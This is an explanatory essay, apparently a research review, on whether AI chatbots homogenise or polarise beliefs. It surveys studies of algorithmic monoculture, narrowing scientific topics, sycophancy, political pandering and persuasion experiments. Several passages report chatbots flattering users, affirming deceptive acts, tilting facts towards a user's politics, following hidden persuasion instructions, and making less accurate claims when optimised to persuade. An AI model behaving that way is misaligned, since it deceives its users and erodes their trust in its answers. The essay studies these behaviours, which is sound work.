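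The loss in this example is about 0.2 percent, and the losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate for specific cases are also modest. In one, three firms would each average 0.552 with human evaluators and 0.551 with the algorithm. In another, the loss is about 4 percent. A much better algorithm removes the problem. If its factor in the example above were 3, the firms would get 6.54 each by sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan also describe a version of the model in which sharing makes no difference, and one with 15 candidates in which the firm that hires second does better with its rival's list than with a separate, equally accurate ranking.

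Jon Kleinberg's earlier paper left open how large the loss could get. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) answer this for a broader version of the model in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. They prove that when no firm can gain by changing its adviser, the firms together get at least half the value that the best possible choice of advisers would give them. They call this reassuring, although the firms could still lose up to half the value. The guarantee also requires that no hire has negative value and that each adviser is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If bias can make advisers violate this last condition by any amount, there is no limit to how much worse the firms' choices can be than the best ones.

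The model applies to choices in which people gain by picking differently. In hiring, they gain because a candidate hired by one firm is unavailable to the other. Two neighbours who ask a chatbot whether a painkiller is safe to take with alcohol, however, can both use the correct answer. We can therefore infer little about shared factual beliefs from the hiring result, but it does apply to investors looking for an undervalued company, publishers looking for an unknown author, and scientists deciding what to study.

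### AI and the range of topics in science

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett had made a similar argument about science in *Nature* in 2024, before Sourati and colleagues. They warned of scientific monocultures, in which a few methods, questions and viewpoints come to dominate. Researchers who rely on AI tools may ask more of the questions that the tools handle well. Because the tools also make these researchers more productive, they may believe they are exploring everything worth exploring when they are exploring only what the tools can handle.

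*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* accepted for publication, looks for this kind of narrowing in the scientific record. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI among 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It found 310,957, or 0.75 percent.

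To measure the range of topics, they used software that represents each paper as a point, with papers on similar subjects close together. They then drew random batches of papers and measured how wide a region each batch covered. The typical batch of AI papers covered a region 4.63 percent narrower than the typical batch of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over two hundred subfields. The popularity of a topic and its funding priority explained almost none of it. The amount of available data seemed to matter most, because AI methods need data and researchers use them where data is plentiful.

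Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another 22 percent less often when that work had used AI. They call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many researchers work around the same popular paper without engaging with each other. But scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. As with the hiring firms, a choice that helps each scientist may be worse for the group.

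The 4.63 percent figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole covers less ground than it used to. A cluster of AI papers on protein structure narrows the range of science only if the scientists who wrote them would otherwise have studied something less common. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and scientists who choose to use AI may differ from others in many ways. Most of the study period came before chatbots. The team calls its results for papers since 2023 preliminary, though these are consistent with the earlier ones.

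A narrower range of topics also tells us little about what scientists believe. Two laboratories can study the same protein and disagree about what it does, while a geologist and a cancer researcher who share no topics may agree on every scientific question either has considered. Concentration can help correct mistakes, because other teams are more likely to check a result when they work on the same problem. Hao and colleagues grant that it may help replication. But the low rate of citation between the papers suggests this benefit may be limited, since teams that ignore each other's work may repeat it without noticing where their results conflict.

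### Which disagreements are worth keeping

One objection to Mill and his successors is that some diversity of opinion is plain error. If a chatbot persuades the last few people who think smoking is healthy that they are wrong, the group seems to lose nothing. Wu and O'Connor point out that doctors who kept exploring the theory that cigarettes promote health would harm their patients. Disagreement can also help people who want to delay action. Tobacco companies, for example, paid for research on asbestos to cast doubt on whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

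Mill would answer that people need opponents to remind them why they believe what they do. But the arguments for a false view could remind them even if nobody still held it, and a chatbot can supply those arguments on request. Mill wanted people to hear arguments from those who really believed them, though, and there is some evidence that language models are a poor substitute. Someone who relies on a model to represent people unlike themselves may get a caricature. Sourati and colleagues describe a model that researchers asked for the views on immigration of a person with impaired vision. Its answer began by saying that it might not be able to "visually observe" the Mexican border.

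The case for variety is stronger where the answer is still uncertain. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reviews the field his earlier paper helped establish and concludes that diverse opinions or behaviour consistently help in models and experiments on difficult problems, such as choosing between two options with similar results or searching among many solutions where several look better than the ones most similar to them. Diversity adds little on easy problems, because people tend to find the answer by themselves. It also slows agreement, and some ways of preserving it can leave a group permanently split.

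Variety helps most while a question is open and people are still running tests that could settle it, particularly if they use different methods. For example, it helps when laboratories are pursuing several explanations for a poorly understood disease. It helps less on whether vaccines cause autism, because researchers have already tested the claim extensively and most people who still believe it are not conducting studies. But a group can be wrong about which questions are settled. Researchers in the 1960s, for example, would have mistakenly said that the cause of ulcers was settled.

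Uniformity may sometimes help people find new ideas. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that AI makes work within a field more alike, but argues that it also puts specialised knowledge into a standard form that outsiders can use. A biologist could then borrow a method from economics that they would never have understood in economists' own terms. Ghafouri expects this only from people who question and recombine a chatbot's answers, and thinks convenience pushes most users towards accepting them. The argument is theoretical, and there is much more evidence that AI makes work more alike than that it leads to new combinations.

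A group can also test a variety of theories even when its members agree on which is best. Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders could give most of their money to the leading theory and a smaller share to less promising ones, or use lotteries to choose among sound proposals. Scientists who all consulted the same chatbot and favoured the same theory could still agree that a few laboratories should test rival theories. This is harder in medicine, where research ethics allow doctors to enrol patients in a trial only if the doctors are uncertain which treatment is better. If every doctor believes that a new treatment is worse, this rule prevents the trial that could prove them wrong.

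## The case that AI drives beliefs apart by agreeing with its users

Some people think that when a chatbot has some idea of who it is talking to, it tilts its answers towards what that person already believes. A billion people could then use the same few models and their beliefs could still grow further apart. People who welcome chatbots as a unifying force and people who fear uniformity both assume instead that users with different views get much the same answer.

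Small changes in a question's wording, or in what a model is told about the user, can shift its answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten contentious topics and varied the wording. One version of a question might say "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants". The change reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, but in only 4.2 percent for three closed commercial models. When the researchers added a short biography of the user, models moved left if it called the user a liberal and right if it called the user a conservative. These labels had much more effect than race, gender, age or education. The study did not test how the answers affect users.

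### Why chatbots agree with people

Post-training explains much of why models agree with their users. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The model could praise the plan or point out its flaw. If human raters choose the praise slightly more often, the model learns to praise, even if no one at the company intended it.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, list other possible causes. A model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to support it, or continue the user's line of thought because that is the most probable text. They don't know how much each cause contributes. A friendly manner may also play a part, according to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The researchers asked models each question with and without a mistaken belief from the user, so they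 could separate errors caused by the belief from errors the model would have made anyway.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with a sycophantic model left participants surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants nevertheless trusted and preferred these models, which gives companies little reason to remove the flattery. The Decoder reports that neither a more neutral style nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI significantly changed their judgements of their own fault.

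Estimates of how common sycophancy is depend on what researchers count. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a test by Aaron Fanous and colleagues in which 58 percent of exchanges about mathematics and medicine showed sycophancy, including cases where the user was right and the chatbot corrected itself. According to Batista and Griffiths, chatbots abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7 percent of cases.

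A chatbot with memory can agree with views its user expressed months earlier. Researchers at Penn State had 38 people use a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, then examined how five models gave personal advice and explained political topics. Context from those conversations made four of the five more agreeable, even where this could reduce accuracy. Kelley and Riedl (2026) found a more mixed pattern across nine models in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. Information about the user made the models more emotionally supportive, but whether it made them defer to the user's views depended on the role they were playing.

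### Political characters who never state their politics

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested whether chatbots adapt to a user's politics without being told what they are. They had DeepSeek play five characters, ranging from a far-right populist to an anti-establishment left-wing activist, in three tones of voice. The characters tried to win over ChatGPT and Grok on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, arguing for their beliefs without stating their ideology. A character ended the conversation with one codeword if it judged that it had succeeded and another if it judged that it never would. The researchers repeated each combination of character and tone 100 times.

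*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the character's starting view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news outlets and books to different characters. For example, 98 percent of Grok's recommendations of the left-wing writer Naomi Klein went to the far-left character.

Some of the characters' views were easy to agree with, though. The far-right character believed that people have a right to question official medical claims, while the mainstream liberal believed that medical professionals should determine whether vaccines are safe. A chatbot can agree with both without contradicting itself.

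The factual questions the researchers asked at the end of each conversation are therefore more informative. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a plain "no" to the centrist and liberal characters more than 85 percent of the time, but to the far-right character only 60 to 70 percent of the time. When it gave a softer answer, it typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no to almost every character.

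So the far-right character heard more doubt about the election but generally heard the same facts. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots hedge less when the scientific consensus is strong and a company would look bad for seeming to question it. This supports Williams on vaccines, but not on political disputes where a chatbot can sound sympathetic without saying anything false.

The audit and Burn-Murdoch's simulation both use AI to play the users, so neither can show how a person's opinion changes. Both findings about the chatbots could be correct, because a reply can lean towards a hardliner's position and still be more moderate than that position. Bisbee and colleagues point out that the simulated users in their audit expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, and call their estimates "a ceiling rather than a floor".

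The researchers then checked the result against real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each user's vocabulary in 7,674 political conversations from −1 (only liberal terms, such as "estate tax") to +1 (only conservative terms, such as "death tax"). They scored ChatGPT's replies the same way and left out conversations where the user had asked for a particular slant. A one-point difference between users went with a 0.32-point difference in ChatGPT's replies. A one-point difference between conversations by the same user went with a 0.42-point difference.

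In the real conversations, ChatGPT did echo its users' words, but this doesn't show that it agreed with their opinions. Some of the paired terms also name different things. A reply to a question about "voter fraud" will probably use that phrase, rather than "voter suppression", just to stay on the subject. The conversations also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

### What flattery does to opinions

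*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants in all, on whether a chatbot's agreement changes what people think. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the first, in which participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate the views of one group and question those of another, and gave it no special instructions for a third. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs.

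Iyer reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group and also reduced certainty. The chatbot without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can harden political opinions when researchers tell it to flatter users, but gives little evidence that GPT-4o did so by default in a short conversation.

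The third experiment separated facts from praise. A flattering chatbot that supplied facts left people with more extreme attitudes than a disagreeable one that supplied facts. When neither supplied facts, there was no difference. The one-sided facts changed people's opinions, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. Participants also saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they were unlikely to notice that the flattering chatbots' facts were one-sided and correct for it.

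### How flattery misleads a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths show with a mathematical model that one-sided facts can mislead people who have no bias of their own. In the model, a user tells a chatbot their hunch, and the chatbot supplies examples that would be typical if the hunch were true. The user takes these for a fair sample and revises their beliefs correctly on that assumption.

Suppose 100 people are wondering why shops in their town have closed. Each thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the main cause is high rents and a 30 percent chance that it is online shopping. Whichever is the main cause explains 80 percent of the closures, and the other explains 20 percent. Seventy people ask a chatbot about rents and 30 ask about online shopping.

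An unbiased chatbot would pick closed shops at random, and after enough examples everyone would discover the main cause. A sycophantic chatbot picks them as if the user's hunch were true, so people who ask about rents mostly hear about shops that rent drove out of business. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, tells them to raise their confidence after one such example to:

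(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90

After a second matching example, people who ask about rents are 97 percent confident that rents are to blame. People who ask about online shopping start out 30 percent confident in that explanation, then reach 63 percent after one matching example and 87 percent after two. After many examples, 70 people are almost certain that rents are to blame and 30 are almost certain that online shopping is.

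The average confidence in the rent explanation is still 70 percent. Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, the average belief in their model stays the same while each person grows surer of their own hunch. The true cause does not affect the outcome, because the chatbot chose its examples to fit the question.

The average squared individual error equals the squared crowd error plus the variance of people's beliefs. On a scale where 1 is certainty about rents and 0 is certainty about online shopping, everyone starts at 0.7. If rents really are the main cause, the squared crowd error is 0.09, and the average squared individual error is the same because the variance is zero. By the end, people have split into two confident camps. The squared crowd error is still 0.09, but the variance is now 0.21, which raises the average squared individual error to 0.30. By this measure, people are on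 average further from the truth than when they all agreed.

The hunch in this example never changes. *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, an article from United Nations University, describes a related model in which the chatbot's approval leads the user to propose a bolder version of the idea, which the chatbot then approves too. In that model too, a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief.

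Batista and Griffiths tested their model on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 their guess and how likely they thought it was to be right. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them a new sequence. The rule was only that all three numbers must be even, but it is easy to guess a narrower one, such as even numbers that rise by two. Someone with that guess learns nothing from 8, 10, 12 but would have to revise it after seeing 2, 8, 14.

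| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

About as few people found the rule with the ordinary chatbot as with the one told to confirm their guesses. With a fifth version, told to praise participants but given no instructions about sequences, 11.8 percent found it. The difference between the confirming and contradicting versions could be due to chance, but the difference between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is too large for that.

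People have little at stake in a number puzzle, and Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the effect could be weaker or stronger for political beliefs. Also, random sequences worked well because the researchers already knew the rule, whereas no one has a complete list of the evidence about immigration from which a chatbot could draw a fair sample.

### How much flattery people get in ordinary use

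The people in the model go wrong because they don't suspect the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think that many real users do suspect it, and their experiment is the best evidence against this third camp. Their standard chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, yet it brought opposing choices closer together. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that AI advice would push choices apart. A version told to be more sycophantic reduced the convergence, but even this version did not drive choices further apart than having no chatbot.

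Their explanation is that people who are used to flattery discount it and keep the information. Participants who used AI at least weekly did converge more than the others. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, however, models an AI that tilts its advice towards what people want to believe. In this model, people who expect the tilt can remove its predictable part, but they still learn less because the AI's messages depend less on the facts.

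The number puzzle and Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks probably gave such different results because the chatbot told people different things. In the puzzle, a participant got only two new sequences and no arguments. In Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations, the chatbot favoured the user's side but still raised points against it, and choices converged more when it raised more of these points. An adviser who favours one side can still improve a decision by mentioning something the person had overlooked.

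To test whether sycophancy is growing, Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these were about as sycophantic as their standard chatbot, with no upward trend over time. This is reassuring, but it does not show that developers have reduced sycophancy. Their participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to conflict with the preference for flattery that Cheng and Rathje found. But Rathje's participants were choosing between flattery and a chatbot that challenged them, so people may well like roughly the amount of agreement they already get.

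First replies to standard messages don't show what happens in a conversation that lasts for weeks. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) cites public reports and early studies suggesting that models can reinforce delusions and conspiracy theories in long, open-ended conversations. Such conversations may be a small share of the total, since most of the political conversations in WildChat were brief, often a single question and answer. But if even 1 percent of ChatGPT's billion weekly users had long conversations like these, that would be 10 million people.

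Chatbots may therefore give similar answers to questions asked without personal context and different ones in long personal conversations. In the pandering audit, the chatbots' language moved modestly closer to the characters' as a conversation went on, most of all for the far-right character, whose language had started furthest away. Two neighbours with opposite politics who each open a new chatbot account and ask about an election result will probably read much the same thing. After a year of discussing politics with it, they might get answers with noticeably different degrees of doubt about the election, though perhaps still the same answer about vaccines. As companies add memory to their chatbots, the software will attach a user's history to more questions, even those of one line.

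## What happens to people's beliefs when they use AI

Most of the evidence so far concerns what chatbots write. To find out whether users' beliefs become more alike, researchers have run experiments in which people talk to an AI and then report what they think. In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the AI a goal, such as moving users away from their views on immigration. Such experiments show how AI can change beliefs when someone wants it to, which may be quite different from how it affects them in ordinary use.

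### AI that argues against the user

Much of this research began with a 2024 study of conspiracy theories by the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then argued against their reasons in a short conversation, while a control group talked to it about something else. Belief in the theories fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Many psychologists had thought evidence could hardly change such beliefs, because people hold them for other reasons, such as distrust of officials.

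In *Just the Facts*, a follow-up with 2,193 people, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out what made it persuasive. They told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, and replaced the conversation with a single message written for each participant. The effect persisted after each of these changes, and shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments.

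This supports Williams's view that chatbots can spread expert knowledge. Someone who gives up a baseless conspiracy theory usually moves closer to the truth and to what most other people think. But the researchers picked people who believed in a conspiracy theory and had them discuss it with an AI instructed to disagree. Believers may be less likely to start such a conversation on their own.

The effects on political opinions have been smaller. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans. A chatbot argued against the most extreme of a participant's views on four issues, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. Those views ended up about 0.27 standard deviations less extreme than those of people who had chatted about firefighters. A blunt chatbot reduced extremity as much as a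 sympathetic one, though the sympathetic one left people with warmer feelings towards those who disagreed with them. Hruschka and Appel measured opinions only straight after the chat, and they did not find a significant effect on extremity in the first experiment alone.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, followed people for longer. The first experiment involved 811 Americans who wanted their country to give Ukraine either more or less support than it was giving. They spent up to six minutes talking to GPT-4o. Walter told the chatbot to persuade one group that support should stay at its current level. This reduced the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative from 1.86 to 1.58 points on a seven-point scale, or 15 percent, although most people did not change their answer. A month later, the group's views were still significantly more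 moderate than the control group's.

The control group talked to a chatbot instructed to make them feel validated and more confident in their opinions. Even so, the gap between liberals and conservatives in that group did not change, which suggests that a few minutes of validation do little to polarize people. In a second experiment, on immigration, a list of arguments moderated people's views about as much as a chatbot that used the same arguments.

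AI may also lower people's confidence more easily than it raises it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken their views on issues such as housing and immigration, or discussed a non-political topic with them. The political conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and the experiment found no evidence that the AI could make them more confident. This is hard to reconcile with the flattery experiments of Rathje and colleagues, in which a validating chatbot did raise certainty. Lower confidence also doesn't necessarily bring people's views closer together, since two people can both become less sure and still disagree as much as before.

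Chatbots can also change how people feel about political opponents without changing their own positions. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, gave 1,983 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. People who talked to an agreeable chatbot from the other party felt warmer towards that party and thought its supporters' views were closer to their own, even though their own positions had not changed. Almost all of the effects disappeared within about a month.

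### AI that argues for one side

Walter's chatbot followed instructions to steer both sides towards the same middle position, so convergence was built in. A political campaign would want its chatbot to pull everyone towards one side. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this one-sided persuasion with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Burn-Murdoch cited this study, later published in *Science*, to justify his 20 percent figure.

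Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved users' opinions by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Giving them information about the user's views and background added less than one point. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive systematically made them less accurate. This may be because the models persuade by supplying a lot of information, and a model that must keep producing new claims for one side may run out of true ones. When told to focus on information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Few people would check 25 claims during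 a chat, so this kind of persuasion could bring people closer together on a question while giving them the same false reasons for their answer.

Many rival groups could also afford to use AI for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly the effect of a far larger commercial model. If only one group had such a tool, it might shift the public's beliefs in one direction, but several groups with opposite aims could make different audiences' beliefs less alike.

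Hause Lin and colleagues found that chatbots had sizeable effects on voters during election campaigns. In their experiments, published in *Nature* in 2025, chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

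These studies disagree about how much conversation matters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, but Walter, and separately Costello and colleagues, found that written text worked about as well as a chat. However, Walter's text contained the full list of arguments, and Costello's message addressed the participant's own reasons. The amount of relevant evidence may therefore matter more than the conversation, so a good article could sometimes persuade people as well as a chat does, if they read it.

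### Influence that nobody asked for

AI may influence people's opinions even when they use it only to write or summarise a text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side as they wrote. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In 2026, the same Cornell group reported in *Science Advances* that biased suggestions shifted opinions on other social issues too, and that warning people about the bias did not protect them.

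*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. The writers in this study accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they were offered. Like the users in Batista and Griffiths's model, they could judge each idea sensibly and still end up with a one-sided view. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect, so this explanation is plausible but still needs testing.

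A summary can have a similar effect even when nobody has told the model to take a side. In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, the sociologist Daniel Karell and colleagues had 1,912 people read about events in American history, such as the Seattle general strike of 1919. People who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries expressed somewhat more liberal opinions than people who read Wikipedia's accounts. An accidental slant like this could contribute to convergence, because everyone who asks for a summary of the same event is likely to get a similar one.

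In all of these experiments, the researchers gave people a task on the topic they were studying. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people talk about whatever they liked. They built a chatbot much like ChatGPT, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then ran the experiment for another eight. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

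The hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Those who did see the arguments still changed their views much less than people in the open conversation, probably because a passing remark in a chat about household bills is less persuasive than several minutes of argument. The hidden instructions also made people rate the chatbot as more biased and made them less willing to recommend it to a friend.

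A slant has more effect when people are already discussing the subject. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. So the effect of AI on political beliefs depends heavily on how often people bring up politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 5.75 percent touched on politics or social issues more broadly.

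### Why a shift in the average is not convergence

Nearly all of these results are changes in an average, and an average can move without people's beliefs becoming more alike. Suppose half of a population thinks that 30 percent of a country's electricity comes from gas and the other half thinks that 70 percent does. An AI then raises the average estimate by five points. It could do so in any of these ways:

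| Who changes their estimate | Estimates of the two halves | Average | Variance | Average squared individual error if the truth is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 30 and 70 | 50 | 400 | 1,300 |
| Only the lower half, by 10 | 40 and 70 | 55 | 225 | 850 |
| Everyone, by 5 | 35 and 75 | 55 | 400 | 1,025 |
| Only the upper half, by 10 | 30 and 80 | 55 | 625 | 1,250 |

An experiment that reported only the average would find the same five-point effect in all three cases. But beliefs converge when the lower half moves, stay as spread out as before when everyone moves, and diverge when the upper half moves. The average individual error falls in every case because the crowd's average moves towards the truth. If the true figure were 20 instead, the error would rise from 1,300 to at least 1,450 in every case, and would rise least when beliefs converged.

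How people's beliefs change depends partly on which AI they talk to. Lin and colleagues assigned chatbots to voters at random, so many people talked to one that supported the candidate they opposed, and this brought opposing voters' views closer together. Outside an experiment, voters can choose a chatbot that shares their views, and its persuasion could then push opposing voters further apart.

Even when two groups move closer together, people within each group may become less alike. The figures in Hruschka and Appel's first experiment hint at this. Participants' average distance from the middle of the scale fell from 4.09 to 3.54, out of a possible 5, but the standard deviation of that distance rose from 1.07 to 1.49. In other words, some people moderated their views a lot and others hardly did. If opinion as a whole was centred on the middle of the scale, its variance equals the square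 of the average distance plus the variance of the distances:

before: 4.09² + 1.07² ≈ 17.9

after: 3.54² + 1.49² ≈ 14.8

On that assumption, the overall variance fell by about 17 percent, even though people on the same side came to differ more from one another. The chatbots that argued back can't account for all of this drop, because the figures include the control group and because people selected for their most extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time.

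Conlon and Schwardmann's finding matters more for ordinary use because their standard chatbot had no instructions to persuade anyone. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations. By a similar calculation, if the two groups were the same size and the variance within each stayed the same, the variance of everyone's choices would fall by only about 10 percent. A 13 percent rise in the variance within the groups would cancel this out. The narrower gap is therefore good evidence that the chatbot pulled people away from their first inclinations, but weaker evidence that it made people more alike overall.

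A few studies measure the spread of opinions more directly. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports the distance between the two most extreme opinions in each discussion group. Discussion narrowed this distance in every condition, but the distance shrank about 50 percent more in groups whose members had first thought the issue through with an AI than in the control groups. Participants converged while talking to one another, and the AI only helped them prepare.

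*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* found that people's answers to fact-checking questions clustered more at the extremes of the scale after they read the AI's response. The researchers describe this as belief strength becoming more polarised. But if most people moved to the same end, they came to agree more. A scale like this combines which answer people favour with how sure they are, so a group that becomes more certain of the same answer can be mistaken for a divided one.

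### Scoring beliefs against known answers

Even fewer studies measure whether AI makes beliefs more accurate, and those that do tend to find modest gains, as Conlon and Schwardmann did. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested people in India, Singapore and the United States, and found that using a chatbot improved their ability to tell true claims from false ones by about 0.10 standard deviations. Written information and links did not significantly improve this ability.

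In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Metaxa and Engler (2026) describe an experiment in which people researched issues such as climate change and immigration. Using a chatbot improved their political knowledge as much as using Google did. This is encouraging for people who would otherwise not have looked anything up, but it suggests that people who switch from a search engine to a chatbot may not become better informed. They could even remember less, since Metaxa and Engler also cite research suggesting that people learn more shallowly from AI summaries than from web searches.

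Conlon and Schwardmann come closest to measuring both convergence and accuracy with an ordinary chatbot. They also asked participants to guess how other people had chosen, which is a factual question. Those guesses converged by 0.11 standard deviations, about half as much as the choices did. But each conversation took at most four minutes, and they did not test whether the effects lasted.

### A trial that could settle the question

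A better test would randomly assign some people to use an ordinary chatbot for several months and others to go without one. Everyone would answer the same factual questions at the beginning and end, and the researchers would report the variance, the crowd error and the average individual error for each group. Some of the questions could be about future events, so that nobody could look up the answer. Questions about values would show whether opinions were converging where there was no correct answer.

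The trial by Velez and colleagues is the closest to this so far, because it lasted eight weeks and let people use the chatbot much as they normally would. But every participant had a chatbot, so the trial measured the added effect of hidden instructions and couldn't isolate the effect of using one. It also measured support for a policy, not belief in a fact. Still, its results give a rough idea of convergence. Opponents of basic income moved 0.057 standard deviations towards supporting it and supporters moved 0.022 towards opposing it, so the gap narrowed by about 0.08. In the open conversation, the shifts were 0.22 and 0.42, which would narrow the gap by 0.64.

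A trial would have to be large to detect a change in the spread of people's answers. Suppose a chatbot reduced the variance of answers to a question by 10 percent, as the calculation from Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggests it might. If the answers were roughly bell-shaped, a trial would need about 2,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this from the final answers alone. A trial with Walter's 811 participants split into two groups could reliably detect only a fall of about a quarter. Asking many questions and using the answers people gave at the start would reduce the number needed, but a small study that finds no change in spread is only weak evidence that there was none.

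A comparison group would also be hard to find. Metaxa and Engler cite a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. Researchers could instead pay regular users to stop for a few months, as economists have done with Facebook. This would show what current users gain or lose from AI, though people who had never used it might respond differently.

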